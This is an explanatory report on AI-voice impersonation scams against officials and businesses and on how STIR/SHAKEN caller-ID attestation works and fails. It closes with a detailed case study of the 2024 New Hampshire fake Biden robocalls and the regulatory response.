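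Signal doesn't verify profile names, so the display name proved nothing, although it looked like an official email address that most people would expect somebody to have checked. The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign* points out that the address wasn't Rubio's, and ASIS International, a security professionals' association, cites an NBC News report that it didn't work at all. A recipient could have discovered that by emailing it.

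Signal was a less suspicious choice of app here than it might have been at LastPass. The Nightly notes that the Trump administration uses Signal extensively, so a foreign minister had reason to think that Rubio might contact them that way. A genuine first message from Rubio would also have come from an account with no chat history.

The State Department attributed the voice to AI. *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star, repeats this claim from the cable. Voicemails leave recordings, so the department may have had better evidence than most victims of live calls, but it hasn't published any. The cable did not identify the recipients, according to Fortune (2025), and none of them has publicly explained how the impostor was detected. American officials suspected that the impostor wanted information or access to accounts.

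### Susie Wiles's contacts

A few weeks before the Rubio messages, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that someone had been impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Senators, governors and business leaders had received texts and calls, and some had heard a voice that sounded like hers. Government officials thought the impostor had used AI to produce the voice, according to a passage of the *Journal*'s report quoted by Commsrisk, a telecoms news site. A White House official confirmed that there was an investigation but did not confirm that AI had been used.

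The impostor seems to have had Wiles's contacts but not the use of her number. Collins and Treene report for CNN that Wiles told colleagues she believed a hacker had got into her personal phone and contact list, because the impostor approached only high-profile people on that list. SecurityWeek quotes President Trump as saying "they breached the phone". Yet the calls and messages came from a different number, and Townhall quotes the *Journal* as reporting that people with knowledge of the matter couldn't determine how the impostor had got the contacts. Someone can copy a contact list, for instance from a backup, without gaining the ability to make calls from the phone.

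A stolen contact list gives an impersonator private numbers that few strangers have, and a senator called on one may well assume that the caller knows someone in his circle. Unlike a stolen account, though, the list doesn't make the call appear to come from the person being imitated. If the senator has Wiles in his contacts, her name won't come up on his screen.

Salon (2025) reports that some recipients still believed the messages came from Wiles. One message asked for a list of people whom Trump could pardon. Recipients grew more suspicious because the impostor asked for a cash transfer, made grammatical mistakes, wrote more formally than Wiles does and used a different number. None of the published accounts describes anyone detecting the impostor by the sound of the voice.

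### The FBI's warnings

The FBI had issued a general warning in May 2025, before the Rubio account existed. It said that since April, impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials, often to other officials and their contacts. After building some rapport, the impostors sent a link that would supposedly move the conversation to another messaging platform but could give them access to the recipient's accounts. The FBI also expected them to go on to use officials' real accounts to reach people who trusted those accounts.

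By December 2025 the FBI had moved the start of the activity back to at least 2023, about two years before the first warning. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) lists cabinet members, White House and state officials and members of Congress among the people imitated, and officials' relatives and acquaintances among the targets.

The December notice describes a typical approach. The impostor sends an ordinary text message and almost at once suggests moving to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There the impostor might discuss trade policy, offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. The impostor then asks for things such as a copy of a passport, a money transfer abroad, an introduction to an acquaintance, or an authentication code that gives access to the victim's contact list.

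Moving between apps helps the impostor because a text can tell the recipient to expect a Signal message from an unknown account, which would normally raise questions. An introduction works even better, because the next target hears about the "official" from a real friend using their own phone.

The FBI advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but adds in the same sentence that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Its advice about the channel is firmer. If someone you know gets in touch from a new number or platform, the FBI recommends checking the new details through one you have already confirmed. Canadian authorities issued a similar warning that June in the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025), which also suggests consulting someone you trust. Senator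 Ron Wyden complained to the FBI that it wasn't doing enough to recommend the protections already built into most phones, according to Krebs on Security (2025). He had a point, since advice on spotting impostors doesn't prevent them from copying a contact list and using it to choose whom to call.

In June 2026 the Italian government reported false WhatsApp accounts in the name of Alfredo Mantovano, a senior official in the prime minister's office, used to ask businesspeople for money (Secolo d'Italia, *La denuncia di Palazzo Chigi*, 2026). In July the FBI described fraudsters who posed as staff of its own complaint centre and used AI-generated videos to approach people whom other criminals had already defrauded. In October the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices before the midterm elections to obtain money and voters' data (Markovic, *Scammers clone candidates' voices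 to steal cash and voter data*, 2026).

The largest figures concern a cruder fraud, in which callers pose as police or government officials. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports that Americans filed nearly 61,000 complaints about such impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses above $1.6 billion. That is about $26,000 per complaint. Callers told most victims that they faced arrest or prosecution. They often spoofed an agency's real number and had little need to clone a voice, because few people know what their local police officer sounds like. The spoofed number helped convince victims that the call was real, much as a familiar voice does in CEO fraud.

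### How much the wrong number mattered

The six cases differ in what the recipient saw and in how well anyone has established that the voice was synthetic.

| Person imitated | What the recipient saw | Who says the voice was synthetic | Reported clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigna, Ferrari | Unfamiliar WhatsApp number with his photograph | Unnamed people familiar with the call | New number and the excuse for it, mechanical tone, unanswered question |
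| Toubba, LastPass | WhatsApp contact outside company channels | The company, which had a recording | Channel, urgency, poor likeness |
| Read and a colleague, WPP | WhatsApp account with Read's photograph, then a Teams meeting | Read, in an email to colleagues | None specified |
| Crosetto | In some calls, a number like the ministry's or its staff's | A ministry official and investigators | Implausible story, checks with the real ministry |
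| Rubio | Signal account named like an official email address | The State Department | None specified |
| Wiles | A number other than hers | Unnamed officials, as a suspicion | Money request, odd language, different number |

In three of the six cases, one clue was the wrong number or channel, and an impostor who controlled the real account would have avoided it. The Ferrari executive would have seen the messages in his existing chat with Vigna, and the caller would have had no new number to explain. Wiles's contacts would have seen her name. At LastPass, an impostor using an official channel would have passed the check that the company asks employees to make. Other clues would have remained, such as the strange request for a currency hedge or the broken grammar, although someone who could read Wiles's old messages could also have copied her style.

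It is hard to say how much the impostors would have gained by controlling the real accounts. A wrong number can't be a very strong defence, because the Ferrari executive answered the call and some of Wiles's contacts believed what they read. Arup's employee also paid, although there is no sign that the fraudsters controlled a genuine account. At least some of the Crosetto calls displayed a plausible number, yet most of the known targets didn't pay. Those targets were a few businesspeople with assistants to screen their calls, so they are not a fair sample of the public.

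The failed attempts are also a skewed sample of all attempts. LastPass publicised its case to warn others, and a security company loses nothing by reporting that an employee did the right thing. A company that has paid an impostor has more reason to keep quiet. Victims who gave away information instead of money, as a foreign minister might have done with the Rubio impostor, may never learn that they were deceived.

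Even a complete list of failed attempts would not show that unfamiliar numbers cause the failures. Suppose that 95 out of 100 impostors call from an unfamiliar number because taking over a real account is hard, and that the number has no effect on whether people believe them. About 95 out of 100 failures would still involve an unfamiliar number. Measuring the effect would require comparing the success rates of calls from unfamiliar and genuine numbers, and the FBI's totals include neither rate. Recipients' own explanations are better evidence, and LastPass cited the channel on the day of the attempt. But people explaining afterwards why they weren't fooled may well mention the clue their training told them to look for.

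Successful frauds come to light when prosecutors get involved. Dagospia's *Ma è così facile fregare chi gestisce i nostri soldi?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Milan prosecutor's office was investigating two alleged frauds against banks, similar to an earlier one, worth €36 million, against the then president of the private bank Fideuram. In one of the two, a bank manager allegedly authorised about €24 million in transfers in May, and investigators recovered part of the money in Barcelona. The fraudsters reportedly combined cloned voices with fake messages and emails. The word "fake" suggests look-alike senders, which would mean that even senior bankers missed the difference, but it could also describe messages sent from a hijacked account.

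## How STIR/SHAKEN signs a phone call

Some people targeted by the fake Italian defence minister reportedly saw a number much like the ministry's own. STIR/SHAKEN is meant to make that kind of spoofing harder. The caller's phone company signs a short statement about the caller's number, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. This works only on internet-based networks, which set up calls by exchanging Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) messages.

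The STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) working group, part of the internet's main standards body, wrote the underlying protocols. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is the American telephone industry's specification for using them. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress required phone companies to adopt the system. They had been deploying it for about five years by May 2026, according to the FCC's *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026).

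### One call, step by step

Suppose the finance director from the earlier example really does call the accounts clerk, from a desk phone with the number 202-555-0143. Her employer buys phone service from an internet-based phone company, which has to decide how much about the call it can vouch for.

It chooses one of three grades, called attestations. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals that also describes the current system, lists the conditions for each.

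| Grade | Did the signing company put the call onto the internet-based network? | Does it know the customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually not; it passes on a call from elsewhere | No | No |

The customer is the director's employer, which holds the account. The phone company assigned the number to the employer, so it can give the call an A. If the employer had brought the number from another phone company and nobody had verified the number's link to the employer, the call would get a B. A company that passes on a call from a foreign network gives it a C, because it has no relationship with the caller. The industry standard also allows a C when a company cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

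The phone company then builds a token called a PASSporT (Personal Assertion Token). With invented numbers, the main part looks like this:

```
{
  "attest": "A",
  "dest":   {"tn": ["12125550178"]},
  "iat":    1796137200,
  "orig":   {"tn": "12025550143"},
  "origid": "3f0c8a52-1d7b-4e96-a2c4-5b8e90d1f673"
}
```

The "attest" field holds the grade, "orig" holds the caller's number, and "dest" holds the clerk's number. The "iat" field gives the time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 10 a.m. in New York on 1 December 2026. "Origid" holds a code that helps the phone company find where in its network the call began. A short header, left out here, gives the signing method and the address of the company's certificate.

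*Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information* (Wendt and Barnes, 2019) sets out this format. Its example mistakenly put the time in quotation marks, as if it were text. A draft revision with the same title (Wendt and Barnes, 2026) corrects the error.

The phone company signs the token with a private key that only it should hold. It puts the signed token in the Identity header of the SIP message that makes the clerk's phone ring, and the token travels with the call through any companies in between.

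The clerk's phone company fetches the certificate, which contains the matching public key, and confirms that an approved authority issued it. It then checks the signature, and this check fails if anyone has changed even a single digit of the token. The company also compares the two phone numbers and the time in the token with those of the call, so a fraudster can't copy a token from one call and attach it to a call to someone else or to a much later call.

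The receiving company cannot test the grade this way. Wendt and Barnes explain that it does not compare the "attest" and "origid" values with anything in the call, and that these values "simply carry additional information from the signer". A successful check therefore proves that the signing company chose an A, but not that the A was justified.

Finally, the clerk's phone company decides how to use the result. It can feed the grade into the software that blocks calls or labels them as likely spam. It can also signal to the phone that the call passed verification, and the phone may then show a tick or words such as "number verified". The clerk doesn't see the token or the name of the company that signed it.

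### Signed, not hidden

A signature leaves the message readable and lets people check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it, so every company that handles the director's call can read both phone numbers and the grade. The FCC misleadingly describes the first company as "encrypting" information into the token and the last one as using the public key to "decrypt" it. Encryption would hide the information from people without the key.

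Wendt and Barnes recommend a new "origid" code for each call, because a company that reused one could let others work out that a set of callers shared a service or a gateway. They are clearly concerned that parties along the call's route could read the token, since this precaution would make little sense if its contents were hidden.

### Who issues and revokes the certificates

The signature is useful only if outsiders can't easily get a certificate. In the United States, three kinds of organisation control access to certificates. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body, sets the rules and chooses a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv. The Policy Administrator gives approved phone companies a credential called a Service Provider Code token. A phone company presents this token to one of 11 approved Certification Authorities, which issues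 the certificate. Certificates expire, so the company has to present its token again from time to time.

To get the credential, a phone company must have a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code, and a listing in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. The FCC complains that these conditions don't include evaluating whether the company is legitimate.

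The Governance Authority can revoke a credential if a company misuses it. But it told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked one on its own initiative, except when companies failed to pay fees or supply revenue figures. It has revoked credentials after FCC enforcement actions, and it has taken up some complaints about wrong grades. In those cases the companies either corrected the problem before losing their credentials or got them back after correcting it. As far as the FCC knows, the Governance Authority has never suspended or removed a Certification Authority.

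The Governance Authority describes its record more favourably. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) argues that an industry-run system can react quickly, citing the many phone companies that STI-GA removed or added in 2025 after FCC enforcement and other orders. Those cases show that it can act fast when the regulator orders it to, but the FCC complains that it rarely acts without an order.

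A phone company may pay a specialist to sign its calls. Under rules that took effect on 18 September 2025 (FCC, 2025), the company must keep records of the arrangement, choose the grades itself, and have the calls signed with its own certificate, so that the signature still names the company responsible for the grade.

### What an A asserts

A valid A attestation on the director's call means that a named phone company vouches that it put the call onto the network, that it knows the customer whose call it is, and that this customer has a right to use 202-555-0143. The signature also makes it hard for the company to deny later that it made these claims.

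The phone company doesn't listen to the call, so its grade doesn't indicate who is speaking, whether software produced the voice or what the caller intends. A call that a visitor made from the director's desk phone would correctly get an A, as would a call from a compromised office exchange.

In the standard, Wendt and Barnes describe the link between customer and number, a "verified association", as typically a relationship between the customer and the device that started the call, such as a subscriber's account with a particular SIM card. The phone company recognises the SIM card or the login and infers the customer from it. On a business line, the customer is normally the business, so the phone company may not know the director's name.

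The industry standard lets each phone company decide what counts as a customer's legitimate right to a number, with only a warning that the company's reputation may depend on how rigorous it has been. Two companies could therefore give the same customer and number different grades without either breaking the standard.

A low grade isn't proof of fraud either. Convo, which provides sign-language relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C. The calls are legitimate, but other phone companies might then block them or mark them as spam.

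### How many calls arrive signed

The newest figures come from companies that sell call-protection services, so they are industry figures and describe each company's own customers or networks. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of the calls its customers received that month arrived signed, the highest share it had recorded. Calls with an A made up 33.8% of all calls, those with a B 5.7% and those with a C 8.0%. (The three grades add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.)

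TransNexus had earlier told the FCC that the share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and blamed the fall at least partly on calls that crossed older links. The later recovery may reflect better networks or a change in which phone companies use TransNexus's products.

Large and small carriers differ widely in how many of their calls are signed. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for more than 150 carriers, measures this for calls between carriers and compares the seven largest American providers (Verizon, UScellular, T-Mobile, Lumen, Comcast, Charter and AT&T) with the rest. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from TNS (2026), those for all of 2025 from an earlier TNS article (2026), and those for the first half of 2025 from TNS (2025).

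| Period | Signed calls, seven largest providers | Signed calls, other providers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 84% | 21% |
| All of 2025 | 85% | 17.5% |
| First half of 2026 | About 85% | About 20% |

Neither group has changed much in a year. The type of line also matters. Among the largest providers in 2025, 85% of calls from mobiles and landlines passed the signature check, but only 35% of internet phone calls did. This is a problem because internet calling gives the caller's side the most freedom to supply a false number.

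A clerk at a company served by a small rural carrier will therefore rarely see evidence of a signature, even on genuine calls. She can't treat its absence as a warning, because most of her suppliers' and colleagues' calls would show no signature either.

### How often an A is wrong

According to TransNexus, the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls (automated calls) among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026. An October 2025 filing cited by the FCC reported that, for the most prolific signers, 93.4% of robocall traffic had an A.

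An A on a robocall can be correct, although these figures are often used as evidence that the grades are wrong. A company that rents a thousand numbers in its own name and makes illegal sales calls from all of them should get an A every time, because it has a right to use the numbers. Across all the signed calls that TransNexus measured, robocalls still made up only 1.6% of calls with an A, compared with 3.8% with a B and 7.8% with a C.

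Spoofed calls are a better test, because no company should vouch for a caller who has no right to use the number. TNS reports that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 had an A. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies, and found that more than half had an A or a B. That figure doesn't show how many grades were wrong, because a company that gives a B doesn't vouch for the number.

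TNS also counts calls with an A from numbers that nobody could legitimately be using, such as those not yet assigned. It puts the share at about 1.6% for the first half of 2026, but gave a figure of up to 13% for 2025. It told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, carriers outside the top tier gave an A to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers. The differences probably reflect different counting methods more than a sudden improvement.

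As a rough estimate, an A doubles the odds that the number the clerk sees is genuine, if genuine calls carry an A as often as calls in general do in TransNexus's data (about 34% of the time) and spoofed calls carry one 17% of the time. Between the seven largest providers, about 79% of calls carried an A in 2025 (93% of the 85% that were signed). Using that rate for genuine calls, an A would raise the odds nearly fivefold. This mixes different samples, and a determined fraudster can look for a phone company that gives out an A freely, so the true benefit may be smaller.

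#### Why phone companies give wrong grades

The FCC names a lack of specific rules about what satisfies each condition as the primary cause, then within a few paragraphs calls dishonest phone companies the main driver. Both problems surely exist, but they need different remedies. Clearer rules help an honest company that has misunderstood its duty, but they don't stop one that is willing to lie.

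An honest phone company may not know who is calling or who holds the number. A business can get its numbers from one phone company and make its calls through another, which then has no record of who holds them. The business may also buy service through one or more resellers, so the company that signs the call has never dealt with the person making it. Some companies rely instead on a general promise from the customer, as Lingo Telecom did before the fake Biden calls of 2024.

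Phone companies also have a commercial reason to keep suspect customers. Numeracle, which sells caller-verification services, argued to the FCC that phone companies can't be relied on to turn customers away because they earn money from the volume of calls they carry. Numeracle would benefit from a rule that gave this work to outside firms, but the phone companies' conflict of interest is real. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. If illegal traffic is that concentrated, removing a few dozen companies could do more than rewriting the standard for the thousands of others.

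### Signatures lost on older links

The older telephone network uses time-division multiplexing, usually with SS7 signalling, and can't carry the Identity header. If the director's call crosses this network, the token is lost, even if the call later returns to an internet-based network. A later company may sign the call again, but it can give only a C because it didn't originate the call. The clerk would then receive a genuine call from the director's own number with the lowest grade or none.

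Some phone companies may choose such routes on purpose. Trade groups told the FCC that scam callers deliberately use older links to remove signatures. TransNexus warned that a phone company could sign all its calls, as the rules require, and still avoid being held responsible for them. But companies often route calls by the cheapest path, so a missing signature doesn't prove that anyone wanted to hide something.

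In April 2025 the FCC proposed giving companies with older equipment two years to either finish moving to internet-based networks or adopt another way to authenticate calls, according to *FCC Rulemaking Targets the Non-IP Caller ID Authentication Gap*, from the law firm Wiley. The FCC considered three industry standards and proposed to accept two, which TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Measures to Close the Non-IP Caller ID* (2025) identifies as in-band authentication and a form of out-of-band authentication.

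In-band authentication carries the information inside the older network's own signalling. With out-of-band authentication, a phone company sends the token over the internet to a server called a call placement service, while the call itself goes over the older link. The company at the far end uses the call's details to look up the matching token, then checks the signature as usual.

This could preserve the A attestation on the director's call, but both ends have to take part and the token has to arrive before the phone rings. ATIS, the industry group that publishes the standards, cautioned the FCC against using them as the primary basis for regulation without separately analyzing whether each one was viable. The FCC still described the proposal as pending in May 2026.

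### Calls from abroad

A call from a foreign network enters the United States through a gateway company. If the call shows an American number and arrives unsigned, the gateway company must sign it before passing it on in SIP. It should give the call a C grade, which identifies the company that let the call in but gives no assurance about the number. Industry groups are working on cross-border authentication, which would allow a signature from one country to be accepted in another. The FCC has asked whether American authorities would have enough power over foreign companies that misused it.

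A scam call may enter the phone network in a different country from the scammer. The bankers' association told the FCC that most illegal calls in its data began inside the United States, because the callers had set up American phone companies to place them. Once the victim answers, the system places a second call to connect the scammer overseas. Scammers can also use SIM boxes, which hold many ordinary SIM cards and can make calls from abroad look local. TNS estimates that more than 15% of calls tagged as spam were linked to large SIM box operations.

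### The FCC's proposals of 2025 and 2026

#### Verified names

In October 2025 the FCC proposed that any phone company that shows its customers that a call has an A attestation must also show a verified caller name, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025). The company where the call starts would have to verify the name and send it securely, perhaps with Rich Call Data, an extension that carries a caller's details along with the signed number. Wiley's *FCC Proposes Tougher Standards for Call Labeling and Foreign Originated Calls* lists another idea, in which gateway companies would mark calls from abroad and the recipient's phone would show the mark.

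The case for the proposal is that people recognise names more easily than numbers. A name checked at the source could also be more accurate than one from today's databases. If the clerk saw her employer's verified name on a call from an unfamiliar extension, she would have better reason to think the call came from the company's phone service.

Several companies and trade groups objected that the name would be unreliable for the same reasons as the grade. TNS urged the FCC to fix the misuse of A before making it a trigger for showing names. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, warned that a dishonest phone company might knowingly pass on a false name. A false name that got past a careless phone company would also make a fraudster's call more convincing than before. Even an accurate name wouldn't identify the person speaking, since it would normally be the account holder's.

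#### Stricter grades and checks on other phone companies

In April 2026 the FCC proposed more detailed customer checks that would require phone companies to collect at least the name, address, government identification number and another phone number of each new or renewing customer. Bode (2026) reports that 16 groups objected on privacy grounds, and argues that the plan would make anonymous prepaid phones harder to get. People hiding from violent partners may need such phones as much as fraudsters do.

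The FCC followed in May with proposals on phone companies. They would have to investigate every "upstream" company that sends them calls, including its real business address, owners and regulatory history, and whether another phone company had refused to serve it. They already have a general duty to take reasonable steps against upstream companies that send a high volume of illegal traffic, but the new rule would cover all illegal calls. The FCC thinks detailed checks are more practical for upstream companies than for ordinary customers, because its database listed about 10,900 phone companies, while Americans had 471 million phone connections.

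The FCC would write the A, B and C grades into its own rules and specify what proves a customer's right to a number. A phone company could rely on having assigned the number itself. For a number assigned by another company, it could accept a delegate certificate, which that company issues to show who may use the number. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would not be enough. The FCC would also forbid companies to sell better grades or deliberately give a call a grade that is too high or too low.

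Resellers that deal directly with callers would have to choose the grade for those calls, since they are better placed to know who is calling. But the larger company that signs the call might then have to give it an A on the word of a reseller it can't check. The FCC asks whether the signing company should keep the final decision.

Phone companies would also have to block unsigned internet calls that show a North American number, except emergency calls and calls arriving at a gateway from abroad. They could no longer deliberately send a call over an older link when a suitable internet route was available. Because blocking unsigned calls could create an incentive to use older links, the FCC asks whether each rule requires the other.

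The Governance Authority would have to vet phone companies before giving them a credential, act on evidence of misuse without waiting for a formal complaint, and report to the FCC every quarter. This may be the most useful proposal, because a dishonest company that loses its credential can't simply promise to follow the new rules.

#### What the FCC had adopted by December 2026

The FCC does not appear to have turned the proposals on verified names, customer checks or stricter grades into binding rules by early December 2026. Its votes in October 2025 and in April and May 2026 only opened them to public comment. The new duties to check upstream companies would begin at least 12 months after a final order is published, so if the FCC adopted an order in December 2026, those duties would not take effect before late 2027.

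The FCC did adopt some narrower measures. Rules published in February 2026 set the same conditions for all companies that can obtain phone numbers directly rather than through another carrier (FCC, 2026). *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to American numbers, to prevent scam calls and espionage. These measures affect who can get numbers but don't change what an A-level attestation means.

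### Canada, France and the United Kingdom

Canada uses the same standards as the United States, but a separate Canadian body governs the credentials. Canada's telecoms regulator required phone companies to introduce STIR/SHAKEN for internet-based calls by the end of November 2021.

France uses the same technology but attaches a stronger penalty. A 2020 law requires phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers and cut off calls that fail, and since October 2024 the companies have had to block unauthenticated calls that show a French landline number. American phone companies couldn't safely block all unsigned calls while nearly half of calls arrive unsigned. The FCC's proposal to block unsigned internet calls would be a partial step toward the French approach.

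In the United Kingdom, Ofcom decided in February 2024 not to require a signing system for the time being. It has concentrated on blocking calls with invalid numbers and on calls from abroad that show British numbers. This avoids the cost of signing every call, but British phone companies have no signed record of who vouched for a number.

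## The 2024 New Hampshire calls: a false number with the highest attestation

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters got a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Their phones showed the number of a prominent local Democrat who had nothing to do with the calls. At least 2,000 of the calls, and probably many more, carried an A-level attestation, the highest level, which means a phone company vouched for its customer's right to use the number.

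### The recording and the number

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. He wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). On the Saturday morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use voice-cloning software. The magician sent back two versions just over an hour later, and Kramer's father paid him $150.

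Few voice-cloning cases are as well documented as this one. Investigators obtained the emails, the audio file and the payment record, and both men admitted their parts. The FCC also cites a voice-security company's analysis that identified the software.

Kramer chose to display the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, whose name the FCC withholds but CyberScoop reports. Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name, which was not on the ballot. Kramer told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local number, and that he wanted one connected with the write-in campaign. The phone company billed both Sullivan's mobile and her spouse's in the spouse's name, so at least one voter's phone displayed that name, which was correct for the number even though the call had not come from it.

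At about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after Kramer had scheduled the calls to begin, a man rang Sullivan to ask about a call he had just received from her number. She told him she hadn't rung him and thought little of it. By about eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She rang one back and reached a woman who said she had heard from President Biden and wanted to be taken off the list. The recording had ended with a different voice telling people to ring Sullivan's number to stop further calls.

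The last fake call went out at 7:12 p.m., before Sullivan understood what was happening. She reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

Nobody has established how many voters stayed home because of the message. The three voters who later sued had realised that the call wasn't from Biden, and all three voted.

### From Kramer to the phone network

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that sells automated calls, and sent it the recording, a list of voters and the number to display. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment and services of Life Corporation, which was under the same ownership and control. Life passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, which signed them and put them on the public phone network. Lingo's customer was therefore Life rather than Kramer.

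The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) counts 9,581 calls, of which Lingo handled 3,978. The other 5,603 apparently went through other phone companies, and the FCC doesn't give their attestation levels. Shortly before the notice came out, Lingo told the FCC that it had given A-level attestation to 13,235 calls from Life showing Sullivan's number, more than the FCC's total for the whole campaign. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of the penalty, and its later documents don't explain the difference.

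### How the false number got an A

Lingo gave the FCC two explanations. In February 2024 it said its equipment had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls with A-level attestation. In March it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC said it was unclear which explanation was accurate.

The second explanation was based on a company policy. Lingo gave an A to calls from any number it had assigned to the customer itself. It also gave an A to calls from numbers that came from another phone company, if the customer had certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their link to the numbers they used. Life had certified this on a one-page tick-box form that Lingo had drafted. The form was dated 2 July 2021, two days after the FCC's deadline for adopting STIR/SHAKEN.

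Two and a half years later, Kramer picked Sullivan's number. The form covered Life's future calls in general and was not evidence about any particular number. Lingo did nothing more to find out whether Life's customers could use Sullivan's.

According to the notice, Lingo relied only on the form. The settlement Lingo later negotiated adds two other grounds, its earlier research into Life and Life's 16 years as a customer. Both gave Lingo some reason to believe it knew who Life was, but neither was evidence that Life had the right to use Sullivan's number.

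The industry standard requires a company giving an A to have "established a verified association" with the number. For example, the company may have assigned the number to the customer, individually or as part of a range. It may have found out that the customer is authorised to use a number from another phone company, for instance through a business agreement or evidence that the customer has access to the number. Or it may be able to track which customer is using a shared number at a given time.

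Lingo's best defence was the mention of a business agreement, since it had one with Life. The FCC answered that a blanket promise of this kind shifts the entire duty to the customer. It also cited a policy of the industry's Governance Authority that treats any A-level attestation on an illegally spoofed call as improper.

Two of the five commissioners concurred in the decision with reservations. Brendan Carr warned against creating new obligations through enforcement. Nathan Simington went further and wrote that "Lingo probably complied with industry standards", because the FCC had never said what checks were enough. He asked whether phone companies now had to make every customer sign a new contract, and what that contract should include.

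The FCC seems to have the better reading of the standard. An agreement that covers a specific number can show that a customer may use it, but a promise to check numbers in future doesn't show that the customer has checked them. Simington has a stronger point about fair warning, because a phone company reading the standard in 2021 would have found no explicit ban on relying on such promises, and the FCC was still only proposing one in 2026.

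On the facts that Lingo gave, the right grade was a B.

### A valid signature on a false statement

Nothing in the FCC's documents suggests that anyone forged Lingo's signature, stole its key or altered a call after Lingo had signed it. A voter's phone company that checked one of these calls should have found a genuine signature and an unchanged number. But the attestation Lingo had signed was false, because Life had no link to Sullivan's number.

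Kramer also never controlled Sullivan's phone. The calls only displayed her number, so a phone company that looked for evidence of Life's right to use it would have found none. If he had called from her stolen handset, an A attestation would have been correct. Better vetting by phone companies can therefore reduce failures like the one in New Hampshire, but it would not stop calls from a stolen phone.

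The false A grade may have made less difference than the headlines implied. The FCC (2024) said in its press release that the grade made other phone companies less likely to detect the calls as potentially spoofed. That is plausible, but the published documents don't show how any voter's phone company used the grade. Calls with a B grade might well have got through too, because Sullivan's number belonged to a real person and presumably had no history of spam, and the campaign took only about an hour.

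### Tracing the calls

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed, according to the magician's court declaration. Investigators had Kramer's name within 17 days.

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces suspicious calls through American phone networks, had identified Lingo by 31 January, and Lingo had named Life. On 7 February Life answered a subpoena and identified Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. The public learned of Kramer's role on 23 February, when the magician spoke to NBC News. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

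The signature probably helped with the first step. The FCC's press release describes caller ID authentication as "a digital identifier for each call" that helps with tracing. An investigator with the token can go straight to the company that signed the call instead of asking each carrier along the route where the call came from. But the FCC credits the Traceback Group with finding Lingo and doesn't say whether the group used the signature.

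Once investigators had traced the calls to Lingo, they depended on company records and subpoenas to go further, because the token doesn't name the customer. The attestation level didn't affect the tracing, since an accurate B rating would have identified Lingo just as well.

Once investigators had found Lingo, the FCC could act quickly. On 6 February it ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told every other American phone company they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo didn't deal with the problem within 48 hours. That threat may have mattered more than a fine, because Lingo's business is carrying calls.

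### Lingo's settlement

The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that its staff had individually verified. They settled in August 2024 for $1 million, payable in four instalments over a year, according to the FCC's *Order* (2024). Lingo admitted the facts about how it had graded the calls and what it had relied on, but admitted nothing else.

The settlement also imposed a compliance plan that lasts 36 months, until August 2027. The FCC can extend it by a year for each breach. Lingo had to appoint a senior manager to oversee it, train its staff and report any breach within 15 days. The main requirements are:

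- Lingo may give a call an A only if Lingo itself provided the number to the caller.
- Before connecting a business's own phone system, Lingo must obtain records of its legal name, good standing, address and phone number, among other things, and confirm that no court or regulator has found it in breach of robocall law.
- Before passing on calls from another phone company, Lingo must make similar checks and confirm that the company has answered tracing requests on time for the past year.
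- Lingo may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for carrying calls.

The first requirement would have prevented the false A, because Lingo had not provided Sullivan's number. The customer checks might not have changed anything, because Life, an established business that Lingo had served for 16 years, could probably have produced the paperwork.

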